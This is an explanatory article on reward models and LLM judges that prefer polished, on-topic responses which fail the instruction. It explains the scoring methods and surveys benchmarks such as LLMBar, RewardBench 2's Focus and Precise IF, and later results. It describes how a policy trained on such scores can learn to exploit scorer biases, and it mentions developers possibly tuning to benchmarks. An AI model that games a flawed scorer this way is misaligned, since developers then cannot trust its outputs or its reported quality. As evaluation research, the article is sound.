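# Reward models and LLM judges that prefer on-topic responses which fail the instruction

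## How reward models and LLM judges score a response, and what a near miss is

Reward models and LLM judges are systems that rate the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use the ratings to compare models, choose among several answers and train new models, largely because human raters are slow and costly. A rating is useful only if it reflects whether the answer does what the user asked. Some answers read well and stay on topic but do something else. If a scorer rates those answers highly, the mistake affects everything the ratings are used for.

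### Prompts, responses and preference pairs

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response, or completion, is the text the model returns. Suppose the prompt is "Name three egg-laying animals that are not birds." One model gives the terse, correct answer "Platypus, sea turtle, salmon." Another writes a graceful paragraph on how robins, penguins and ostriches lay and guard their eggs, which doesn't help the user because all three animals are birds.

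A programmer could check this answer against a list of birds, but answers to most requests can't be checked that way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is correct or incorrect, so one can only ask which people like better. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels come from human raters, another language model or a known right answer, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models.

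### How a reward model turns preferences into a number

A reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output a number instead of text. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes, the model reads the prompt and the response together, and a small added layer converts its internal state at the last word-piece into a single score, the reward. Developers then train it on preference pairs. The rule that links rewards to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

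$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_c)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_c)} + e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

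$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the correct list of egg-layers a reward of 0.5 and the bird paragraph 2.0, but the list is labeled as better. The difference is −1.5, so the model's probability for the right choice is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. With the two rewards swapped, the probability would be 0.82 and the loss 0.20. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap has a size of one minus the probability of the right choice, so training corrects the badly scored pair about four and a half times as strongly as the well-scored one.

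Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, and a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Because both responses in a pair have the same prompt, the model can reduce the loss a lot by learning only what good responses look like in general. The labels record preferences, which are a proxy for correctness. If the raters had mistakenly preferred the bird paragraph, training with the same loss would have raised its reward.

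### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with judging instructions, the user's request and one or more responses. It needs no special training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) present an early and influential judging prompt, written for a set of 80 two-part questions. They instruct the judge to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also caution it against letting the length or order of the responses affect its verdict, and ask for a short explanation before it chooses A, B or a tie. The bird paragraph would do rather well on depth, creativity and detail, but the prompt doesn't specify how much those should weigh against naming the wrong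 animals.

A rubric is one way to settle that beforehand. It is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight, and the judge decides yes or no on every criterion separately. *EvoRubrics* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule, in which the weights of the satisfied criteria add up and the sum is divided by $W^+$, the total of the positive weights:

$$S(a,R) = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{W^+}$$

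In this formula, $a$ is the response, $R$ is the rubric, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Negative weights can penalise faults. A rubric for the egg question might give 2 points for naming three animals, 3 if all of them lay eggs, 4 if none is a bird, and 1 for clear writing. The correct list then scores 10 out of 10, and the bird paragraph scores 6 out of 10. If the rubric's writer had forgotten the bird criterion, both would score 6 out of 6.

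Terminology varies. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, classes LLM judges as "generative reward models" and calls models that output a number "scalar reward models". Below, "reward model" means a model trained to output a number, and "scorer" means either a reward model or an LLM judge. Practice has been moving toward judges. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training that no longer uses scalar reward models. DeepSeek uses a program called a verifier for results that a program can check, and a judge with rubrics for everything else. The judge is the same network that is being trained to write the responses.

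### Judging singly, in pairs or in lists

A judge can look at one response at a time (pointwise), two (pairwise) or many (listwise). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares how much work each method takes. Ranking ten responses pointwise takes ten judgments. Ranking them pairwise takes 45, one for every possible pair, because preferences can be circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) and ordinary sorting skips comparisons by assuming they are not. Listwise judging puts all ten in one prompt, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

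Pairwise and listwise judges can show position bias, a tendency to favour responses in certain positions. Zheng and colleagues' cautious remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, count a win only if the same response wins both times, and treat anything else as a tie. This doubles the 45 judgments to 90. Pointwise grading avoids position bias but may miss small differences between responses, and its absolute scores can shift when the judge model changes. If a correct solution exists, the judge's prompt can also include it as a reference.

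The format may matter for the egg question in particular. A pointwise judge sees only the bird paragraph and has to notice the words "not birds" without another response for comparison. A pairwise judge also sees the correct list, which might expose the error or might just look thin next to the paragraph. A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on pairs but scores each response separately.

Tests of scorers usually report accuracy, the share of cases in which the scorer ranks the correct response first. Random guessing gets 50% with two responses and 25% with four. Malik and colleagues use sets of four, with one correct response and three wrong ones, for most of their benchmark. An accuracy of 60% is therefore weak on pairs but respectable on sets of four. If a scorer gets only 30% of pairs right, which is well below chance, something about the wrong responses must be raising their scores.

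### Where the scores go

The simplest use of an LLM judge is to compare models. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench give each model a fixed set of prompts and have the judge grade the responses.

Scores are also used to choose among responses. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ responses to one prompt, the scorer assigns them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the user sees only the response with the highest reward. This does not change the model, but it favors responses that the scorer overrates. Rejection sampling selects responses in a similar way, then trains the model on them.

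Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the model directly. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and the scorer rates them. An optimisation algorithm then makes responses with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the average is taken over responses to the same prompt. If four answers to the egg question earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, and the policy shifts toward the answer that earned 0.9. If that answer was the bird paragraph, the policy becomes more likely to write about birds. A penalty usually limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, whether or not the scores are right.

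Sometimes one judge fills several of these roles. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses the same judge model to supply the reward during training and then to grade the trained policy on four benchmarks. Any bias in that judge toward the wrong kind of answer would raise both the training reward and the benchmark scores, so the benchmarks would not reveal it.

### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is a response that is on topic and plausible but does not do what the instruction asked. The bird paragraph is a near miss because it names three animals that lay eggs but ignores the question's key condition. A soup recipe would also fail, but a scorer could reject it on topic alone. "Platypus, sea turtle, bat" fails differently, because it attempts the right task but gets a fact wrong, although the distinction is not always clear.

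Some near misses fail the original instruction but would be good answers to a similar one. The bird paragraph would be fine for "Describe three egg-laying animals." Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built test pairs on this idea in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, and Malik and colleagues did the same. One of Malik and colleagues' prompts asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses are sensible essays on other questions: the bombings' effect on international relations, their environmental impact and the change in American public opinion.

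Other near misses address the right question but break one constraint, a stated requirement such as a word limit or a forbidden letter. One prompt from Malik and colleagues asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected responses explain the Greek root well but do not end every sentence with an emoji, which a verifier can check without judging quality.

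A near miss can also be the familiar answer to an altered question. Many people know the riddle about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks weighs more. If the question is changed to compare two pounds of feathers with one pound of bricks, "They weigh the same" is wrong, but it is still the answer associated with the riddle. Its appeal doesn't come from skillful writing, since it is only four plain words.

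These categories overlap. "That are not birds" is a constraint, so the bird paragraph both breaks a constraint and answers a neighbouring instruction. The categories are most useful for describing how a researcher produced the wrong response, because the method determines how else it differs from the right one.

In the egg example, the bird paragraph is close in topic, but it is also longer and better written than the list. A scorer might wrongly prefer it either for its topic or for its length and writing quality. Writing out all four combinations of these two factors helps separate their effects.

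| | Names animals that are not birds | Names birds |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | "Platypus, sea turtle, salmon." | "Robin, penguin, ostrich." |
| Polished | A paragraph on the platypus, the sea turtle and the salmon | A paragraph on the robin, the penguin and the ostrich |

A scorer that prefers the polished answer about birds to the terse correct list could be responding to polish, length or content. Comparing the two terse lists removes the differences in polish and length, so a scorer that still picks "Robin, penguin, ostrich" is responding to content, perhaps because birds are the animals most people associate with eggs. A penalty on length would not correct that error. Comparing the terse and polished answers about non-birds isolates the preference for style, since both are correct. Zheng and colleagues call one form of this preference verbosity bias, which means favouring longer responses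 even when they are less clear or less accurate than shorter ones. Lambert argues that style is a large part of what readers value in a response. A preference for style becomes an error when it outweighs the task.

Showing that scorers make this error does not show that policies learn from it. To test a scorer, researchers can give it pairs with a known right answer and count how often it picks that answer. Testing whether a policy learns from the error takes a training run and a check on whether the policy answers neighbouring questions more often afterwards. The two results can differ because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy writes. A scorer might fail on pairs that researchers designed to be hard and still do little damage, if the policy hardly ever suggests birds to someone who has ruled them out. Conversely, an error too rare to show up in a benchmark might matter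 a good deal once a policy starts producing responses that trigger it and writes more of them with each update.

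## Benchmarks that pair an instruction with the answer to a similar one

A test of near misses needs pairs in which one response is plainly wrong, and ordinary preference data has few of them. Zeng and colleagues found a typical case in AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for studying training on human feedback. The instruction asks for a single question with a yes-or-no answer, and the two responses are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The recorded label marks the first as better, but a judge that picks the second has made no mistake. Human raters agreed with each other on only 66% of AlpacaFarm's comparisons and 63% of those in MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues. Chance agreement would be 50%.

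Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. The Natural set contains 100 cleaned-up pairs from existing preference data. The other 319 pairs make up the Adversarial set, where the wrong response tends to look good. Its largest subset, Neighbor, has 134 pairs in which the wrong response answers a similar instruction instead of the one given.

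### How to build a pair from two questions

A Neighbor pair starts with an instruction $I$ from one of three public collections of instructions and answers. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, compares $I$ with the other instructions in the same collection $D$. The neighbour $I'$ is the closest one that stays below a similarity cap $\epsilon$:

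$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

The search caps similarity because the closest instruction is often a paraphrase, and a good answer to a paraphrase would also be right for the original. If the cap were 0.85 and the three closest instructions scored 0.93, 0.81 and 0.60, the search would skip the first and take the second.

A fairly weak model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, generates the right response by answering $I$. The wrong response is the collection's existing answer to $I'$, which comes from a stronger source (OpenAI's text-davinci-003, ChatGPT or a person, depending on the collection). Zeng and colleagues intended this mismatch because, if the wrong response reads better than the right one, a judge has to take the instruction into account to get the pair right.

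In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The search for a similar instruction returned a question about how to calculate a cube's surface area in general, and the stored answer to that question explained the formula $6s^2$ in two sentences. The weak model answered the original instruction with 144, which Zeng and colleagues corrected by hand to 96. In the finished pair, the right choice is the number 96 alone, and the other response is the explanation of the formula.

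Before this manual check, Zeng and colleagues filtered the candidate pairs with four judges built on ChatGPT. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. If most of the eight favoured the right response, the researchers discarded the pair as too easy. They then read the remaining pairs and repaired or discarded any with a wrong or debatable label. To test how clear the final labels were, authors who had not curated the pairs judged a sample, with two authors per pair. The two agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%).

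The rest of the Adversarial set uses other methods. For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 rewrote the instruction and ChatGPT answered the rewrite. For example, a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" became one about "bigger fish to fry". For GPTOut (47 pairs), GPT-4 wrote a deliberately unhelpful answer to the original instruction. Zeng and colleagues wrote the 46 Manual pairs themselves.

### What the scorers of 2023 did

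The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three judges prompted only to choose the better output. The last two columns show reward models from AlpacaFarm, one trained on labels from language models and one on labels from people.

| Set | Pairs | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2-70B | Reward model, LLM labels | Reward model, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
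| Neighbor | 134 | 64.2 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 38.1 |
| GPTInst | 92 | 76.6 | 29.3 | 25.5 | 20.7 | 30.4 |
| GPTOut | 47 | 76.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 59.6 | 51.1 |
| Manual | 46 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Chance is 50% throughout. On Neighbor, GPT-4 scored about 64%, well above chance, compared with 95% for the experts. With 134 pairs, the sampling error is around eight points either way. The reward model trained on LLM labels got 24 of the pairs right, so reversing all its verdicts would have given it a higher score than GPT-4's. The plain prompt accounted for some of GPT-4's errors, since adding rules that put the instruction first raised its score to 78.7%.

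Showing GPT-4 one response at a time instead of both together made almost no difference to its accuracy. When it graded each response separately from 0 to 9, it scored 63.8% on Neighbor, with ties counted as half right. It gave both responses the same grade in about a third of the pairs, and gave the wrong one a higher grade in roughly a fifth.

### Why the scores fall below chance

The filter explains some of the low scores on Neighbor. Suppose a judge gets 850 of 1,000 pairs right and a researcher discards those 850. The judge then scores 0% on the remaining 150, though its error rate on the full set was 15%. Another judge with the same error rate would still score 85% on those 150 if its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, but 0% if it made exactly the same errors. LLMBar's filter is looser than this, but it still largely accounts for ChatGPT's 17.9%. Scores on Neighbor therefore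 don't measure how often a judge errs on neighbouring answers in everyday use.

The filtering did not use LLaMA-2 or the two reward models, yet they also scored far below chance. They must share many of ChatGPT's errors, so something about these pairs leads several kinds of scorer to prefer the wrong response. The reward model trained on LLM labels may have learned the errors from those labels. Falcon, another open model of the time, scored 44.4% on Neighbor for a different reason. Its verdict usually changed when the two responses swapped places, and a judge that chooses by position averages close to 50%.

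The most obvious explanation for this preference is that the wrong response is better written. A Neighbor pair sets a terse correct answer against a polished wrong one, like the list of non-birds and the paragraph on birds, so we can't tell from a wrong verdict whether the judge chose based on content or polish. The manual corrections don't fix this, since changing 144 to 96 leaves the answer as terse as before.

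GPTOut is a partial control because its wrong responses are poor attempts at the original question. The two reward models scored 59.6% and 51.1% on it, against 17.9% and 38.1% on Neighbor. Both preferred the wrong response more often when it was a sincere answer to a different question than when it was a poor answer to the same one. We would expect this if the models mostly rate how good a response is by itself. But GPTOut has only 47 pairs, and it differs from Neighbor in other ways, including who wrote the wrong answer.

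### The same pairs with later scorers

RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark that became the most widely used one for reward models, soon reused LLMBar's pairs in its Chat Hard set. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace most of the set's labels to LLMBar and the rest, about a tenth, to MT-Bench. The MT-Bench labels reflect grades from GPT-4, which gave one response 7 or 8 out of 10 and the other 5 or 6. Chat Hard therefore inherited LLMBar's stronger writers and its ChatGPT filter, and it also gave developers a public score to improve.

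*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models and two newer reward models as scorers on the whole Adversarial set. Its basic prompt already contains rules against bias, so the fair baseline is the 79.3% that the 2023 version of GPT-4 reached under the same prompt. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 84.5%, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 88.6%, and the open model Llama 3.1 405B scored 83.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the model family behind the original ChatGPT, still scored only 36.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B was near chance at 50.9%.

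The reward models improved even more. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B reward model reached 84.6%, and OffsetBias, a much smaller one trained on data meant to reduce judging biases, reached 77.1%. AlpacaFarm's two reward models had averaged 31% and 38% across the four adversarial subsets. So the weakness is not inherent to reward models. It is harder to say how much of the gain would carry over to new pairs, because LLMBar had been public for more than a year by then. Malik and colleagues observed that scores on the old RewardBench predict scores on their new one less well for outside models than for models they trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had tuned to the old benchmark.

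A prompt can also make a strong judge less accurate. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt that AlpacaEval uses to rank chatbots, its accuracy on the Adversarial set fell from 84.5% to 70.2%. The Arena-Hard and WildBench prompts lowered it by six and nine points, respectively. On MT-Bench pairs, which are labeled by human preference, all three prompts did better than the basic one. Prompts that help a judge predict general preferences can evidently also make it more tolerant of on-topic responses that fail the instruction.

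### Focus, a version with better-matched writers

Malik and colleagues rebuilt the test from scratch for RewardBench 2 and called the new set Focus. They took 495 prompts that people had typed to chatbots and used a language model to rewrite each one with slight differences. The correct response answers the original prompt, and the three wrong responses answer the altered versions, as in the atomic bomb example. Random guessing would score 25%.

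Focus avoids many of Neighbor's problems. Its right and wrong responses come from the same pool of eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, so the design no longer gives the wrong ones a systematically stronger writer. It also doesn't filter items against a particular judge. However, its labels were checked less thoroughly, because Malik and colleagues verified the method by hand but did not read every item.

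The best reward model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the right response first on 98.4% of the prompts, and several others passed 95%. General-purpose judges did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 84.1%, Claude Opus 4 86.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 92.1%. Oddly, the smaller Gemini beat the larger one and the older Claude beat the newer one.

Some of the gap between judges and reward models may come from the scoring. Malik and colleagues tested each judge both by having it choose among all four responses at once and by having it grade each from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method worked better. A judge that gives the right response and one wrong response the same top grade earns half a point, and such ties were common. Reward models almost never tie because they output numbers with many decimal places.

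Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which lets us see what a Focus score depends on. They used two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs, which its makers selected from public data to produce reward models that score well on existing benchmarks. The table shows the percent accuracy on Focus for the best overall model of each combination.

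| Starting model | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 71.3 | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 63.2 | not reported | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not reported | not reported | 86.5 |

The choice of training data changed the score by 7 to 22 points. Increasing model size didn't help, as both 70B models scored lower than their 8B counterparts trained on the same data. When trained only on the Tulu mix, the reward models ranked an off-topic response first on 24% to 37% of the prompts, even though a capable judge had labelled every training pair. This is probably because the responses in each pair share a prompt, so a reward model has little need to use the prompt to rank them, and making the model larger doesn't change that.

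### What a high Focus score can mean

Results from very small models suggest that Focus doesn't require much understanding. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares several ways of training a reward model from the same starting point. With Qwen3-0.6B, the standard method got 16.4% on Focus. This is significantly below the 25% chance level, so the reward model preferred off-topic responses, and there was no ChatGPT filter or deliberately weak writer to explain it. With the 1.7B version, the same method got 30.3%.

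Another method in the same comparison bases the reward on how much training has raised or lowered the model's probability of writing the response. It brought the 0.6B model to 70.9% on Focus. On the benchmark's factual questions it raised the score by less than a point, and on prompts with a precise constraint the score fell from 28.1% to 25.0%, which is chance. Apparently a model can usually pick which of four essays matches the prompt even when it can't tell whether a response meets a simple constraint.

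A model could pick the correct response to the atomic bomb prompt by matching a few words. The prompt asks for reasons for and against, and the correct response introduces arguments from each side, while the wrong ones introduce influences, long-term effects and shifts in opinion. Word matching is a legitimate way to notice a near miss, but it would fail on "egg-laying animals that are not birds", where the paragraph about birds repeats most of the prompt's words.

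A scorer could also use a less legitimate cue that comes from how the responses were made. Real users type carelessly (the atomic bomb prompt has no capital letter or question mark), and a language model's rewrites are probably tidier. If tidier prompts lead to slightly different answers, a scorer could learn to recognise the odd one out without comparing it to the prompt. The smallest reward model's below-chance score is weak evidence that the two kinds of response differ in a way a scorer can detect. A simple check is to score the four responses with the prompt blanked out, since an accuracy far from 25% would then have to come from the responses alone.

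### Labels that stronger models reject

The third thing behind a Focus score is the labels. Land and Bikel audited those of seven benchmarks, including both RewardBenches, using the choices of 114 models from 2023 to 2026. (Land is also an author of RewardBench 2.) They borrowed a tool from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of test questions together. In their version, the probability that model $m$ picks the labelled answer to item $i$ is

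$$P(y_{im} = 1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ the item's difficulty and $a_i$ the steepness of the curve. The curve approaches $c_i$ for very weak models and $d_i$ for very strong ones. On a sound item it should rise towards 1. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag the item if the second curve fits better. A flag therefore means that stronger models are less likely to agree with the label.

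About 10% of the items in each set were flagged (41 of 412 in Chat Hard and 42 of 406 in Focus). In one flagged item from LLMBar's Neighbor set, a user's 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The response labelled correct recommends a compatible material and an optimal temperature without naming either. The response labelled wrong suggests glue stick, a heated bed, slower printing and a wider base. It solves the user's problem better, and is labelled wrong only because it was written for another question, apparently one about warping. In a flagged Focus item, the user asks about the first case of religious worship. The response labelled correct emphasizes a temple from about 9600 BCE, while a rejected one cites burials some 100,000 years old.

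When Land and Bikel counted only the clearest flags, between 4.0% and 6.7% of the items in the LLMBar parts of Chat Hard remained flagged, close to the 5% on which Zeng and colleagues' experts had disagreed. The share was much higher in the MT-Bench part, at 8 of 45 items (18%). In one of those, GPT-4 had given the higher grade to a response claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

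The audit would flag a correct label if strong models all chose the same attractive wrong answer, which is an important weakness for near misses. Land and Bikel concede that it's impossible to tell from the responses alone whether the label or the models are wrong, and their method did flag six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test that experts wrote and validated. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for each side, and it judged 81% of all flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste. But GPT-5.4 is a strong model too and could make the same mistake. Land and Bikel also read the clearest cases themselves, which is stronger evidence, and examples like the 3D prints are convincing on their own.

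If the 81% holds for Focus, about 8% of its labels are wrong or debatable, and a scorer with perfect judgement would score in the low nineties. The Skywork model's 98.4% is then too high. It missed 8 of 495 prompts, so it must have agreed with the label on at least 34 of the 42 flagged items. Land and Bikel found that, across all the preference benchmarks, it agreed with flagged labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. They suggest that its 40 million training pairs may overlap with the benchmarks, or that its makers optimised for them, but they can't tell which because the training data isn't public.

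For Focus there is also an innocent explanation. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, another reward model in Malik and colleagues' results, scored 97.6%, which by the same arithmetic means it agreed with at least 30 of the 42 labels. The labels follow a single rule, that the response written for the prompt is correct, and a scorer that mostly rewards topical fit will agree with that rule even where the off-topic answer is more useful. One flagged item asks whether brain MRI scans ever involve dyes. The response labelled correct discusses the brain but makes medical errors, while the top rejected response is accurate but drifts to the liver. Agreeing with the label there is defensible but isn't evidence of better judgement, and differences between Focus scores above about 92% probably mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 80.5% is too low for bad labels to explain fully.

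### How far the finding still holds

The 2023 finding is out of date as a claim about scorers in general. Good scorers no longer prefer a polished answer to the wrong question over a plain answer to the right one, at least when the two questions differ as much as they do in these sets. By 2024 the best judges were within seven to twelve points of expert agreement on LLMBar's own adversarial pairs, which still included the better-written wrong answers. The general judges in the Focus results date from the first half of 2025, and labs have since released several stronger generations. The newer models should do better, because in Land and Bikel's fit, accuracy rises more steeply with model ability on Focus items than on any other part of RewardBench 2 that they audited.

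The error persists in cheaper scorers, which are common in training because a scorer has to rate huge numbers of responses. A standard reward model trained only on AI-labelled preferences ranks an answer to a different question first on a quarter or more of Focus prompts, and a small enough one does worse than chance. The wrong responses in Focus miss the whole question. When the wrong response answers the right question but breaks one stated requirement, even the Skywork model's score drops from 98.4% to 66.3%.

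## Benchmarks where the wrong response breaks one stated requirement

A response that breaks a requirement is harder to catch than the off-topic essays in Focus. It has the right topic and attempts the right task, and nearly all of its words could also appear in a correct response. A scorer that only measures how well a response fits its prompt therefore has almost no basis for telling the two apart. To do that, a scorer has to identify the requirement that was broken and check the response against it.

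A scorer can fail to identify a requirement or fail to check it correctly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, describe a user who wants a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. One response contains 16 p's and the other 13. They are otherwise about equally good, since both ask about the user's preferences and name no college. An LLM judge called Rubric-ARM wrote the letter count down as a rule before judging, but it miscounted and preferred the response with 13 p's in both orders, on all three repeats. In one order it found that only this response met the requirement, and in the other that neither did but this one came closer. Liu and Wang's own judge, which runs a short program to count the letters, picked the right response all six times.

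Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge missed a requirement or checked it incorrectly, and the two errors need different fixes.

### Precise IF

Malik and colleagues built Precise IF, the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, from 160 prompts that people had typed to chatbots. They added one constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", to each prompt. The constraints came from the taxonomy of IFBench, which Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* to test whether language models follow 58 unusual requirements that a program can check. Malik and colleagues removed combinations that made no sense, such as a rule about variable names in a prompt unrelated to code. Five strong models then answered the prompts, and verifiers sorted the answers. Each finished item has one response that meets the constraint and three that don't,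 so guessing scores 25%.

All four responses to a prompt in Precise IF come from the same model. Malik and colleagues did this because each prompt asks for both a good answer and compliance with a constraint, and it isn't obvious whether a poor answer that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. Using one model keeps quality roughly equal, so the better response is the one that meets the constraint. For the same reason, they dropped the harshest constraints (one required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet) and read every item to confirm that compliance hadn't spoiled the answer. Precise IF therefore avoids the main flaw of LLMBar's Neighbor set, where the wrong response came from the stronger model.

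The violations can be slight. The item about the root meaning of "politics" requires an emoji after every sentence. One rejected response puts three emoji after its last sentence and none elsewhere, so a scorer that only checks whether emoji are present would accept it.

The table sets the 2025 scores, in percent, beside those on Focus.

| Scorer | Focus | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 66.3 |
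| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 45.0 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 61.9 |

Skywork's 66.3% was the highest Precise IF score. With 160 prompts, the sampling error is seven or eight points either way, so its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro may be due to chance. The gaps between the Focus and Precise IF columns are far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest Focus score in the table and the second-highest Precise IF score, so the two sets seem to measure rather different abilities.

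Malik and colleagues' own reward models show the same pattern. Training on the Skywork pairs instead of the Tulu pairs made them better at judging whether a response stays on topic, but did not reliably improve their ability to check a detail. When the starting model was Tulu 3 8B SFT, the change raised the Focus score by 22 points and the Precise IF score by only 2, from 35.6% to 37.5%. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it raised Focus by 16 points and lowered Precise IF by 7. None of the best models they report for each mixture scored above 45% on Precise IF.

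Very weak reward models score near chance on these benchmarks, whereas they score far below it on Neighbor. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Qwen3-1.7B reward models trained in four different ways scored between 21% and 33%. The wrong response is no more attractive than the correct one, so a scorer that misses the violation can only guess. Responses in everyday use are rarely so evenly matched, and a scorer that misses the violation would then prefer whichever response is better written.

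### Scores since 2025

General models have improved on Precise IF. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 71.3% for GPT-5-mini and 68.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Wen, Niu and colleagues also retested the Skywork reward model and got 64.4%, close to its original 66.3%, so the old and new figures should be comparable.

How the developer sets up the judge matters about as much as which model it is. In *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 45.0% with a plain prompt and 76.1% with a page of written guidance on how to judge instruction following. A language model had derived the guidance from 100 of the 160 prompts, leaving only 60 for the test, so the margin of error is about eleven points either way, well below the 31-point gain. Because the guidance came from labelled items in the same set, some of the gain may reflect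 the set's own convention that the constraint outranks everything else. Even so, the model could presumably already recognize many of the violations it missed with the plain prompt, but gave them too little weight or did not check for them.

Liu and Wang's judge with the letter-counting program has only 4 billion parameters and scored 55.0%, or 59.4% when it judged each response five times and averaged the results. They count ties as errors, while Malik and colleagues give partial credit for ties to judges that grade responses separately, so these figures are slightly low by comparison. The same judge scored 69.6% on Focus, below several rivals, because a letter-counting program can't tell whether an essay answers the question.

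### Two sets of simple pairs

Two other benchmarks test the same skill with simpler designs. The instruction-following part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, contains 512 prompts with 32 responses each. The prompts come from IFEval, a popular chatbot test whose constraints a program can check. Malik and colleagues argue that building a reward-model benchmark from a test of finished models risks contamination. This weakens any claim that reward models' scores on the benchmark predict finished models' results on the test.

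The other benchmark, by Peng and colleagues, is also called IFBench, but it tests judges, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench tests the models that write the responses. GPT-4o synthesised the judge benchmark's 444 pairs. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a program can't check many of the constraints. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash got 80.2% of these pairs right and the Skywork reward model 62.8%, where chance is 50%. No human checked the labels, so it's hard to know how much of the remaining error comes from the judges rather than the labels.

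### How IF-RewardBench ranks responses

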